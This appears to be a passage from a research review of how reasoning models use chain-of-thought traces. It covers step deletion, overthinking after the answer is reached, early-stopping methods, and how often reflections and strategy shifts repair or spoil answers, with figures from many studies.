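Removing steps cumulatively avoids part of this problem, because deleting the last remaining copy of a result has an effect. Nikankin and colleagues did this with the five models they used for their probes, three of which were distilled. They kept only problems that the models couldn't usually solve without reasoning, removed steps that gave away the answer, and dropped everything after the point where the answer could first be recovered. They then deleted steps one by one, as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and assigned the remaining text a fairly high probability.

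Deleting steps in an order based on their measured influence on later steps left 18–31% of them, depending on the model and benchmark. A random order left 22–33%, and in one of the ten comparisons it left fewer steps than the influence-based order. So a model can usually recover the answer from less than a third of the steps, even with the explicit answers removed. But a random order works nearly as well, so there is probably no single set of essential steps. When two steps contain the same result, the one that remains may be the one the procedure tried to delete last.

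In *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ranked the steps in a trace by the model's average uncertainty about the next token as it wrote them, then replaced the lowest 80% with a placeholder. The model wrote only its final answer from the shortened trace. A distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model kept its accuracy of 88.2% on MATH-500. The shortened traces had only 30% fewer tokens, so the deleted steps were mostly short. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 56.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

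The effect on accuracy depended heavily on which steps were deleted. In a test on 50 problems, deleting steps at random began to lower accuracy once about 40% of them were gone, while deleting the least predictable steps lowered it immediately.

The researchers support their method with a theorem that limits how much information a step can add about the answer once all the other steps are known. The limit is the model's uncertainty when it wrote the step. A predictable step may still have been necessary. The digits of a long multiplication, for example, add no information in this sense because they follow from the two factors, but the model may still need to write them out. A duplicated result adds no information either, however much the model relied on it.

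### Removable afterward or unneeded at the time

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a step was useful when the model generated it from whether the model still needs it to answer. Derivation A, for example, scores 0.90 when the model has just written it, but we can delete it from the finished trace because derivation B also gives 54. We could delete B instead, but not both. The model may also have written B only because A had given it a result to check. To find out whether the model needed A at the time, we would have to resample the trace without A.

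Finished traces are also easy to shorten because they tend to repeat their answers. If five steps state the answer and we delete half of all steps at random, at least one of the five will survive about 97% of the time. Which steps we delete still matters. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of shortening 1,000 traces for a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model. It reports that answers stayed stable when a map of the dependencies between steps guided the deletions, but diverged when the researchers just cut the traces to the same length.

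Deleting text while the model is still working is a harder test, because the model has to continue without it. *Free()* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) paused Qwen3 models every 5,000 tokens and used an add-on module to choose passages to delete. The team had trained the module on deletions that didn't reduce accuracy in eight continuations. Average accuracy on six difficult benchmarks rose from 44.2% to 48.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 69.2% to 70.5% for the 235-billion-parameter one. Keeping old text can apparently reduce accuracy, and the team found that very long traces often ended in repetitive loops.

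Poor choices of what to delete did more damage here than they usually do in finished traces. Two methods deleted text according to how much attention it received, and the smaller model got stuck in loops, which lowered its accuracy to 42.1% and 37.7%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the deletions, it once removed the coordinates the model had set up for a geometry problem, and the model wrote them out again.

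Other researchers use the distinction between temporary and lasting text in training. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) trains models to mark exploratory work and conclusions separately, so that the exploratory work can be deleted once there is a conclusion. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) traces which steps the final answer builds on and assigns each step credit during training based on this. A correct step that nothing depends on may get less credit than a short transition that later deductions depend on.

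But text that a model can safely lose partway through a trace may still have been useful. A failed attempt can rule out an approach, and *Free()*'s module can delete the attempt only after the model has written it, when it may already have led the model to drop that approach.

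## Reasoning that continues after the answer is reached

A model that has reached an answer often keeps writing. It checks the answer, derives it a second way or tries other candidates. Researchers call this overthinking when the extra text wasn't needed. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for any reasoning that is unnecessarily long, redundant or complex, but this definition doesn't provide a way to tell which reasoning was unnecessary.

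*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) is an early account of how models built in the style of OpenAI's o1 keep reasoning after they reach an answer. It includes a response in which QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model, gives 13 solutions to one question. Between 76% and 80% of QwQ's responses contained two to four solutions, as did about 60% of DeepSeek-R1's. Both models tended to write more solutions for easier problems.

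### Where overthinking begins

To measure overthinking, researchers have to choose the point where it starts, and recent studies choose differently:

- Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, force a trial answer after every step and take the first one that matches the model's final answer, right or wrong.
- Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, take the first forced answer that is correct.
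- Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, force 16 answers at each cut and take the shortest beginning of the trace with the highest share of correct ones.

The table shows an invented trace of 1,000 tokens. The right answer is 40, but the model ends up answering 36.

| Tokens kept | Trial answer | Correct out of 16 |
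|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 200 | 36 | 2 |
| 400 | 40 | 9 |
| 600 | 40 | 14 |
| 800 | 40 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 5 |

The first trial answer to match the final one comes at 200 tokens, so by that measure 80% of the trace is overthinking. The share is 60% if measured from the first correct answer, at 400 tokens, and 40% if measured from peak accuracy, at 600. If we also require the trial answer to stay the same at every later cut, it settles only at the end of the trace and there is no overthinking.

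The first two measures differ here only because the final answer is wrong. If the model had stopped at 800 tokens and answered 40, both would start at 400 tokens. Both can start too early because they count the brief flips in forced answers that Datta and colleagues filter out.

Searching the written text for the answer has a similar problem. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) locate the first sentence by which a program can extract a correct answer. They consider it unsafe to stop there because the number may be part of an unfinished calculation or a provisional statement. To shorten a trace, they move forward from that sentence until the model, when prompted for a final answer, gives the same answer and ends its reasoning.

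Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, define overthinking as reasoning that continues after the gain in accuracy from one more piece of reasoning has dropped below a threshold, so the starting point isn't tied to any single answer. This definition is closer to what people care about, but it requires choosing a threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose zero for one model and one percentage point for another after looking at the models' accuracy curves.

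### How much text comes after the answer

Min and colleagues found that 41–52% of reasoning tokens come after the first match. They tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, three of them distilled from R1, on mathematics and science questions. The figure includes traces with wrong final answers and traces where the first match was only a passing guess, so it overstates how much text follows a settled answer.

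Guan and colleagues found a higher figure in 92,448 traces they collected from three distilled R1 models, two Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after the point of highest accuracy, and accuracy was 9.0 percentage points lower at the end of the trace than at that point. The share of tokens after that point was lowest for GPT-OSS-20B, at 41%, compared with 65–74% for the other models.

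| Benchmark | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with full trace | Tokens after the peak | Points lost after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| AIME, 2024–2026 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 |

MATH-500 had the most late text but lost the least accuracy, so the amount of extra text is a poor guide to the harm it does. Reasoning as a whole still helped a great deal on every benchmark, including the two where accuracy fell the most after its peak.

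Part of the measured loss is an artifact of picking the best of many noisy measurements. A GPQA trace averages about 5,700 tokens, which gives roughly 22 cuts. If a model had a 50% chance of answering correctly at every cut, the highest accuracy among 22 samples of 16 answers each would still be about 73%. The method would then report a loss of 23 points even though the model's chance of answering correctly had not changed.

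Guan and colleagues' data show this effect. Using only 4 of the 16 answers per cut raises the measured loss to 11.1 points and the share of late tokens to 74.7%. Both figures fall with each increase in the number of answers and are still falling at 16, so the true values are probably somewhat lower than the published ones.

Traces that never produce a correct answer also distort the share of late tokens. Their accuracy is zero at every cut, so the earliest "best" point is the start and the whole trace counts as overthinking. Cutting such a trace would save tokens, but the model failed to solve the problem rather than continuing past a correct answer.

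Outcome-based training may increase the amount of text a model writes after reaching the answer. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way, words related to checking became more common both after the first correct answer and before it, where checking may have helped the model find the answer.

### When further reasoning loses a right answer

Caldarella and colleagues distinguish verbose overthinking, where the answer stays right, from harmful overthinking, where the model reaches a right answer but ends with a wrong one. On GPQA, harmful overthinking occurred in 22.1% of traces from a Qwen3 model and 20.3% from another open model, InternS1. On the 2025 AIME, the rate was 33.3% for both. If Qwen3 had always stopped at its first correct answer, its AIME score would have been 91.7% instead of 58.3%.

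These rates probably overstate how often a model abandons a solution it has found. Qwen3's AIME traces averaged 372 steps, and a trace counts if the answer forced at any one of them is correct. On a four-option question, a guess is right a quarter of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should matter more on multiple-choice questions, yet harmful overthinking was more common on open-ended ones (24% versus 11% in their tests with images). That is a fair point, but open-ended questions may also be harder or lead to longer traces.

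*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports a much lower rate. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer early and a wrong one at the end in 100 of 2,936 traces on MATH problems, or 3.4%. The rate stayed between 1% and 4% under other definitions of the final answer, though it also depends on how often the researchers cut the trace to ask for an answer. The two papers used different models, problems and spacing between cuts, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the gap between 3% and 33%.

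The same paper also shows why a trace may still recover after a wrong forced answer. At 90 points where the model had the right answer, the researchers inserted a sentence saying it had made an error and giving a different number as the answer. When forced to answer immediately, the model was right only 32% of the time and gave the inserted number 64% of the time. Even so, the best decision at that point was to let it continue reasoning.

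*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 cases in which a 32-billion-parameter R1 model went from a right answer to a wrong one on AIME problems. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In 16 it had drifted into another line of reasoning, and in 10 the text had degraded. The sample includes only cases that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same kind of reconsideration corrects a wrong answer.

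### Over-verification and exploration

A model can use extra text to confirm one answer or to move between several. To distinguish the two, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide traces into pieces that each contain an answer, and label whether each piece verifies, corrects or abandons an earlier answer. They then drew each trace as a graph, with a node for every distinct answer, and merged the graphs for similar questions.

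Traces in which the model proposed at least three different answers followed two patterns. In the "Late Landing" pattern, early answers are mostly wrong, the right one tends to come last, and the model then verifies it repeatedly. Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed this pattern. In the "Explorer" pattern, the right answer can come up at any stage, and the model may leave it to try another. Only the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, followed this pattern, so it could be peculiar to that model.

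Extra text affected accuracy differently in the two patterns. On a set of date-arithmetic questions, stopping Qwen3-235B-A22B after the eighth piece raised its accuracy from 52.9% to 63.3%, because further exploration had been leading it away from right answers. The same cutoff raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy only from 83.8% to 84.8%, so its further verification was mostly just using tokens.

Cutting repeated checks helped one model and hurt the other. In their next test, Zhang and colleagues stopped each trace once the model had verified the same answer twice in a row, which halved the length of both models' traces. Qwen3-235B-A22B gained about 9 points compared with its full traces, while Qwen3-32B lost about 15. Requiring three verifications in a row brought Qwen3-32B back to 80.2%, with traces still about 40% shorter than normal. So at least some of the reasoning after the second check was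 correcting wrong answers, even though it looks redundant in a finished trace.

### Stopping early

Methods that stop a model early have to work without knowing the right answer, so many rely on how confident the model is in its trial answer, or on whether several trial answers in a row agree. Min and colleagues applied both rules to finished traces to see where each would have stopped. The trial answer was wrong at 44% of the stops based on confidence and 64% of those based on agreement. The full trace later reached the right answer in 42% of the confidence failures and 55% of the agreement failures.

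Agreement between trial answers is a poor signal to stop because a model can give the same wrong answer several times while it is still working. When reasoning was stopped after three matching answers in a row, the answer was wrong about three-quarters of the time on the 2024 AIME and 37% of the time on the easier MATH-500.

The table gives some of the paper's results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The last row is PUMA, the method the paper proposes. PUMA uses a small model to detect when a step repeats the one before it, and only then prompts the reasoning model for a trial answer. It normally stops the reasoning if that answer has high confidence and stays the same at the next repetition. A separate rule handles traces stuck in a loop.

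| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens saved | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 94.4% | – | 83.3% | – |
| No reasoning | 91.8% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 56.5% |
| Stop when trial answers agree | 57.0% | 87.8% | 0% | 94.4% |
| Stop at high confidence | 94.8% | 34.9% | 83.3% | 10.5% |
| PUMA | 94.2% | 28.8% | 90.0% | 21.0% |

Stopping when answers agreed was much worse than not reasoning at all. This resembles Dalton's addition experiment, where a model interrupted partway through a sum did worse than one that answered immediately. PUMA used 26% fewer tokens on average across the five models without lowering average accuracy. Its AIME gain here was two questions out of 30.

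A gain of two questions is well within the noise. For the distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model, Min and colleagues report 43.3% on the 2025 AIME with full traces, while Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) report 36.7% for the same model in *DyCon*. These scores also differ by two questions, though neither run used early stopping.

Some methods suppress the words that introduce a reflection. In Tu and colleagues' tests on this model, banning words like "wait" shortened MATH-500 traces by about a third and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.6%. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy fell from 50% to 40%. Their method estimates from the model's activations how much reasoning is left, and makes these words less likely when the estimate is low. It reduced tokens on the AIME by only 16%, but accuracy didn't fall.

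On hard problems, a model can also produce a long trace without working on any one idea for long enough. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) calls this underthinking. QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 changed approach more often both on harder problems and in responses that ended with a wrong answer, and they sometimes abandoned a promising approach too soon. Stopping such a trace early wouldn't give the model time to finish the approach it had dropped.

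Shortening traces doesn't necessarily reduce harmful overthinking either. Caldarella and colleagues tested image-reasoning models with a rule that stopped them once their answer had stayed the same for two steps. The average trace fell from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. The rule can stop a model on a wrong answer, since wrong answers can also stay the same for two steps.

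Guan and colleagues calculated how well a stopping rule could do if it knew the accuracy at every cut of every trace. It could match the accuracy of full reasoning with 14% of the tokens, or raise accuracy from 72% to about 81% with 59%. Setting one limit per question for all of its traces would take 35% of the tokens to match full reasoning, so the best stopping point depends on the trace as well as the question. These are upper bounds that use the answer key, and the three published methods the team tested fell short of them.

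### The value of a check that usually changes nothing

Reasoning that doesn't change the answer can be called wasted only if there was a way to tell beforehand that the question didn't need it. Studies of overthinking often overlook this condition. On GSM8K, for example, reasoning raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy from 74.8% to 91.5% and made its responses almost nine times as long. Zhang and colleagues conclude that about 80% of the extra computation was wasted, since the model could already answer most of the questions without reasoning, but nobody knew in advance which questions those were.

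The same applies to a single check. Let p be the probability that the current answer is right, r the probability that a check repairs a wrong answer, and s the probability that it spoils a right one. The expected change in accuracy is

gain = (1 − p) × r − p × s

Suppose the current answer is right in 900 of 1,000 traces, and a further check corrects 30% of wrong answers but spoils 1% of right ones. The check corrects 30 answers and spoils 9, so accuracy rises by 2.1 points. In about 96% of the traces, it leaves the answer unchanged. A reader of one of those traces would probably call the check redundant, and deleting it afterward would not affect the answer.

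The gain disappears when p × s equals (1 − p) × r, which here means a spoiling rate of 3.3%. How much spoiling a check can afford depends heavily on how good the answer was to begin with:

| Current answer right | Gain with r = 30%, s = 1% | Spoiling rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +14.5 points | 30% |
| 90% | +2.1 points | 3.3% |
| 98% | −0.4 points | 0.6% |

The same check therefore helps on a hard problem and slightly hurts on an easy one, which is a reason to let models check more on hard problems. This fits the finding in *When More Thinking Hurts* that the best token budget on MATH-500 varied by a factor of 7.5 with difficulty.

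Repeating a check usually helps less than doing it the first time. After the first check in the example, 92.1% of the answers are right, and the wrong ones are mostly errors the check has already missed. If a second check of the same kind corrects only 5% of those errors and makes 1% of the right answers wrong, accuracy falls by about half a point. A check that uses a different method may avoid this because it is more likely to catch what the first one missed.

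The formula doesn't account for the extra computation that longer traces require. A gain of 2.1 points may not justify doubling the length of every trace, and a developer could reasonably stop well before the expected gain reaches zero.

Guan and colleagues' measurements show roughly where further reasoning stops helping. Early in a trace, an additional step raised accuracy more often than it lowered it. Later, most steps left accuracy unchanged, and in some stretches more steps lowered it than raised it. However, only the longest traces reach those stretches, and they probably come from harder problems, so the same models may stop benefiting much earlier on easy ones.

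## How often a revision changes the answer and whether it helps

Whether checking helps depends on how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it replaces right answers with wrong ones. Researchers can count both in ordinary traces by comparing the successive answers a model states.

### Confirmatory and corrective reflections

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to mark every line in a trace that gives an answer to the question. They call these answers candidates and the text between two successive candidates a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if it keeps a right answer right or repeats the same wrong answer, and corrective if it changes a wrong answer to a right one. They tested eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, four trained with reinforcement learning (including DeepSeek-R1-0528) and four distilled. Each model wrote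 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems.

More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The pattern was the same for both kinds of model. Text after the first candidate answer used 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure makes correction look rarer than it is, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. Suppose 80 of 100 traces start with a right answer and 20 with a wrong one, and each trace then contains five reflections. If the model corrects four of the wrong answers, it has fixed a fifth of its errors, but only 4 of the 500 reflections (0.8%) are corrective.

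When Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B, a distilled model, at its first candidate answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9% and the traces became about 30% shorter. Letting the model continue therefore corrected about a fifth of the answers that were wrong at that point, after subtracting the right answers it spoiled. Part of the accuracy loss may come from the detector stopping at lines that weren't really answers.

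These counts leave out any changes the model makes before its first candidate answer. If a model tries a substitution, gives it up and then gets the answer by factoring, the whole attempt counts as the first try. This matters most on hard problems, where the first candidate answer appears later in the trace. The study therefore measures the value of checking a stated answer, but provides little evidence about the value of abandoning a bad approach before reaching an answer.

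### Training on traces with more reflection

Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from reflections. They built six training sets of 28 million tokens each by cutting correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B at the first candidate answer for one set, the second for the next, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on these sets.

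With the Qwen3-8B traces, models trained on six candidates per trace were on average 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later reflections for 0.3, even though the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. The six-candidate training set had half as many different questions, so the gain didn't come from seeing more problems. Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with many reflections shows several ways to solve the same problem.

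Training on successful corrections didn't make the models better at correcting themselves. The experiment varied the share of training traces that contained a correction from 0% to 100%. After a wrong candidate answer, the fine-tuned Llama model's next candidate was right 5.0% of the time at one extreme and 5.3% at the other. For the Qwen model, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%.

Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two models from MiroMind AI, the company where most of the team worked. Both had been trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter one, but it raised the contribution of reflections by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Since better first answers leave fewer errors to repair, this means the models repaired a slightly larger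 share of the errors that remained. Reinforcement learning could also have improved revisions made before the first answer, which this method can't detect.

### Changes of strategy anywhere in the trace

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for changes of strategy throughout the trace. They trained three small chat models (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) using GRPO, and collected more than a million traces at successive stages of training. All three worked on MATH-500. The smallest also solved cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one of them.

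d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted a trace as containing a shift if it had a phrase such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially revised its plan. About 6.3% of traces met both conditions. In the smallest model, traces with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. They conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable inference rather than a mechanism for self-correction.

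Most of that gap comes from mixing the three tasks. About 83% of the smallest model's shifted traces come from Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved with or without a shift. If shifts had no relation to accuracy within any task, pooled accuracy would still be about 5% with a shift and 16% without.

Separating the tasks doesn't remove differences between problems. A model may backtrack more on hard problems, which it is also more likely to get wrong. The paper therefore includes regressions that compare traces of the same problem:

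| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Raw difference in accuracy | Difference within problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | +10.5 points | +3.3 points (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 2.6% | −18.4 points | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 1.5% | −37.9 points | −8.3 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 5.0% | −17.6 points | −5.3 points |

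In mathematics, more than half of the raw difference disappears, and for the 7-billion-parameter model more than three-quarters does. The size of the remaining difference is uncertain. When the researchers analyzed each sampling temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens) separately, the smallest model's difference on MATH-500 was 6.2 points at the highest temperature and between 0.3 and 1.1 points at the other three. The combined estimate of 8.3 points is larger than all four. The sign is more consistent, since every within-problem estimate for mathematics is negative.

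### Why revisions can look harmful when they help

Even comparing traces on the same problem can't show that shifts cause wrong answers, because a model has more reason to reconsider when its trace has already gone wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 traces for a problem. Sixty start correctly and will end in the right answer whether or not the model shifts. The other 40 start with an error and will end in a wrong answer unless a shift corrects it. The model shifts in 3 of the good traces and 20 of the bad ones, and the shift corrects 6 of those 20. Traces with a shift are then right 39% of the time (9 of 23) and traces without one 74% of the time (57 of 77), even though the shifts caused no wrong answers.

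| | Traces | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reconsidered | 23 | 9 | 39% |
| Model did not reconsider | 77 | 57 | 74% |

In these 100 traces, reconsidering never did harm and raised overall accuracy from 60% to 66%, but traces that contain it are 35 percentage points less accurate than traces without it. Controlling for the problem in a regression would not change this negative association, because all the traces come from one problem.

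Revisions can also be associated with higher accuracy. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that carry out intermediate steps internally instead of writing them out. On multiple-choice questions, the leading answer switched and stayed switched in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases. In 72% of the reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong one whose wording was closest to the question. These models may often start with a superficially attractive option, and a reversal could then indicate that they had corrected that mistake. As with the negative results, comparing cases with and without a reversal doesn't establish how the reversal itself affected accuracy.

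### How the count depends on the detector

The shift rates from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro are low partly because of how the study was designed. Their detector counts a shift only when it finds both an explicit phrase and a change of plan, records "no shift" whenever the judge is unsure, and checks only the first 4,096 characters of a trace. The mathematics prompt also limited responses to 750 tokens, which left little room for a second approach.

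Their figures for DeepSeek-R1 are inconsistent. The main text gives a shift rate of 0.00–0.25% on MATH-500, but the detailed results give 4.7–5.2%. In those results, R1 was right only about 54% of the time without a shift and 20% with one. Reasoning models usually solve more than 90% of MATH-500, so the short format or the strict matching of answers probably caused many of the failures. These data are therefore weak evidence of what R1 does in a trace of normal length.

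In longer traces, by contrast, backtracking is normal even when the answer is correct. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, analyzed 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. They had the same model, with reasoning off, score every line for how strongly it reconsiders earlier work. At a moderate threshold on this score, 77–80% of the correct traces on the 2024 problems contained at least one backtrack, as did 98–99% of the wrong ones. The presence of a backtrack alone is therefore a poor sign of failure.

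Timing separated correct traces from wrong ones better. At a slightly lower threshold, the first backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. Backtracks made up 4–5% of lines in the last twentieth of correct traces and 21–25% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also had more clusters of backtracks, about 4.7 per trace compared with 1.8 in correct ones.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi use these clusters as a signal for when to stop a model, which can work even if the clusters don't cause the errors. The late difference could arise because a model tends to stop once it has an answer that it doesn't go on to question. A model that never reaches such an answer will still be searching near the end of its trace. The researchers matched traces by relative progress, which corrects for length but not for this tendency.

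### Forcing a second pass

An experiment can avoid the selection problem by making the model reconsider even when it would not have done so on its own. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let each model answer, then queried it again with an added sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider." On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The gains on crosswords and Rush Hour were below half a point.

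The counts of changed answers also show how often the second pass repaired or spoiled an answer:

| Model, on MATH-500 | First pass right | Second pass right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model was as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong answer. Its accuracy rose because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that was right 80% of the time would lose about 14 percentage points. The Llama model lost accuracy, so a prompt to reconsider doesn't reliably help, even among small models on the same problems.

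The smallest model gained more accuracy when it had been uncertain. Its accuracy rose by 15.4 points in the one-fifth of mathematics traces where its choice of tokens was least predictable, compared with 5.8 points in the rest. The model may have responded better to the cue in the uncertain traces, but those traces also had more errors to repair, with only 20% right on the first pass.

A fresh attempt has the same expected accuracy as the first, so trying again can't by itself explain the gain. But the second pass also came with a new token budget, which could help a model that had run out of tokens on its first attempt. The researchers tried three other wordings of the prompt, but all of them asked the model to reconsider. Testing whether that request mattered would require a second pass with the same number of tokens and a neutral prompt.

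A forced second pass also differs from a revision within a trace because it comes after a complete answer, at a point the researchers chose, whether the attempt was good or bad. The model makes spontaneous revisions partway through, often in response to something specific in the text. Forced and spontaneous revisions could therefore have different, even opposite, effects. The 8.41 points are an estimate of one prompting method's value, so they neither confirm nor contradict the negative association for spontaneous shifts.

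Second attempts can also succeed without fixing the problem the model identified. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3, to invent trick questions that met explicit rules, explain why the rejected ones had failed, and replace them. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Only rejected questions got a second attempt, so the score couldn't fall. When a replacement failed too, it broke the same kind of rule as the original 85% of the time. That rate was similar whether the models used their own advice (84–85%) or were simply told to try again (89%). The improvement may have come mainly from having more attempts.

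### Noticing a conflict without repairing it

Guo, Qin and colleagues tested models at a point closer to spontaneous revision, just after a model notices that its answer doesn't fit. *AhaPro* (2026) contains 400 rebus puzzles, which encode a word or phrase in the shape, position and sound of letters and pictures. In an English example, the letters M and A appear inside a large E, which gives "M, A in E", or Maine.

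The team compared the answer each of 11 recent models first favored to the model's final answer. The models corrected between 3% and 23% of wrong first answers and changed between 0% and 11% of right ones to wrong ones, and every model had a net gain. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong ones. At least four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, so their traces are explanations written on request.

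In 33–67% of the traces where a model pointed out a conflict, no effective revision followed. Models also found better interpretations and then dropped them. Doubao 2.1 Pro failed to keep 653 of the 1,084 improvements it found. An improvement can mean using more of the clues or explaining them more consistently, so an improved interpretation can still give the wrong answer.

Guo and colleagues then asked whether the earlier reasoning hindered the models. They cut traces from two Qwen models just after the first conflict and before any repair. The model then continued either from its full reasoning or from only the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

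| Result of one continuation | Qwen 3.7 Plus, full reasoning | Qwen 3.7 Plus, summary | Qwen 3.8 Max, full reasoning | Qwen 3.8 Max, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its wrong answer | 34 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 21 of 44 | 4 of 44 |
| Repaired a wrong answer | 6 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 5 of 44 | 7 of 44 |
| Lost a right answer | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 | 4 of 31 | 9 of 31 |

When a summary replaced their earlier reasoning, the models changed wrong answers much more often, but mostly to other wrong answers. The increases in corrections were too small to be statistically significant, and the models also abandoned more right answers. Earlier text therefore seems to make a model keep its answer, whether right or wrong. The summary is shorter than the reasoning it replaces and worded differently, so the experiment doesn't show which features of the earlier text cause this effect.

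In another test, the models wrote three continuations and then chose among the answers. Removing the earlier reasoning raised the number of puzzles where Qwen 3.7 Plus produced the right answer at least once from 8 to 16 out of 60. It chose the right answer in 7 of the 8 puzzles with the earlier reasoning and 10 of the 16 without it. A revision can therefore fail because the model didn't find a better answer, or because it found one and chose another.

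### Switching approaches too early

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, the study of underthinking, reports that wrong responses by o1-like models used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched approach 418% more often. A model might switch because it had found no good approach, so the researchers tried to check whether the abandoned approaches could have worked.

They divided each wrong response into separate approaches. Two distilled R1 models then received each approach with the correct answer and judged whether it could lead there. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one approach that a judge was fully confident in. The researchers also define an underthinking score, averaged over wrong responses:

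score = average of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first promising approach / total tokens)

In one 7,681-token response by QwQ-32B-Preview, the first approach was promising and ended after 411 tokens, which gives a score of about 0.95. The score is zero if no approach is promising.

The judging method may exaggerate both results. In a validation test, it wrongly accepted about 18% of incorrect approaches. If these errors were independent, a response with seven incorrect approaches would have about a 75% chance of having at least one judged promising. The errors probably aren't fully independent, but responses with more approaches still have more chances to be misjudged. A single early misjudgment also gives a response a high score.

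Better evidence comes from changing how often models switch approaches. The same researchers lowered the probability of words that introduce a new approach, such as "alternatively", while QwQ-32B-Preview was writing. They report higher accuracy on all three test sets, so at least some switches were harmful. But when Tu and colleagues banned reflective words such as "wait" in a distilled model, accuracy fell. The two results are compatible if models make both useful and harmful switches, and suppressing these words reduces both.

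More recent methods try to distinguish them. *SmartSwitch* (2025) encourages models to explore promising ideas more deeply before moving on. It also found that a distilled R1 model abandoned approaches within 100 tokens more often on harder problems and in wrong answers, as we would again expect if difficulty caused both the early switching and the errors. *SteadyThought* (2026) trains models on preferences at the points where they might switch, so that they continue with promising approaches but can still abandon others.

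### Designs that would isolate a revision's effect

The most direct way to measure what a revision contributes is to compare continuations from the same text:

1. Cut a trace just before the model reconsiders.
2. Generate many continuations and sort them by whether the next sentence reconsiders earlier work.
3. Compare how often each group reaches the right answer.
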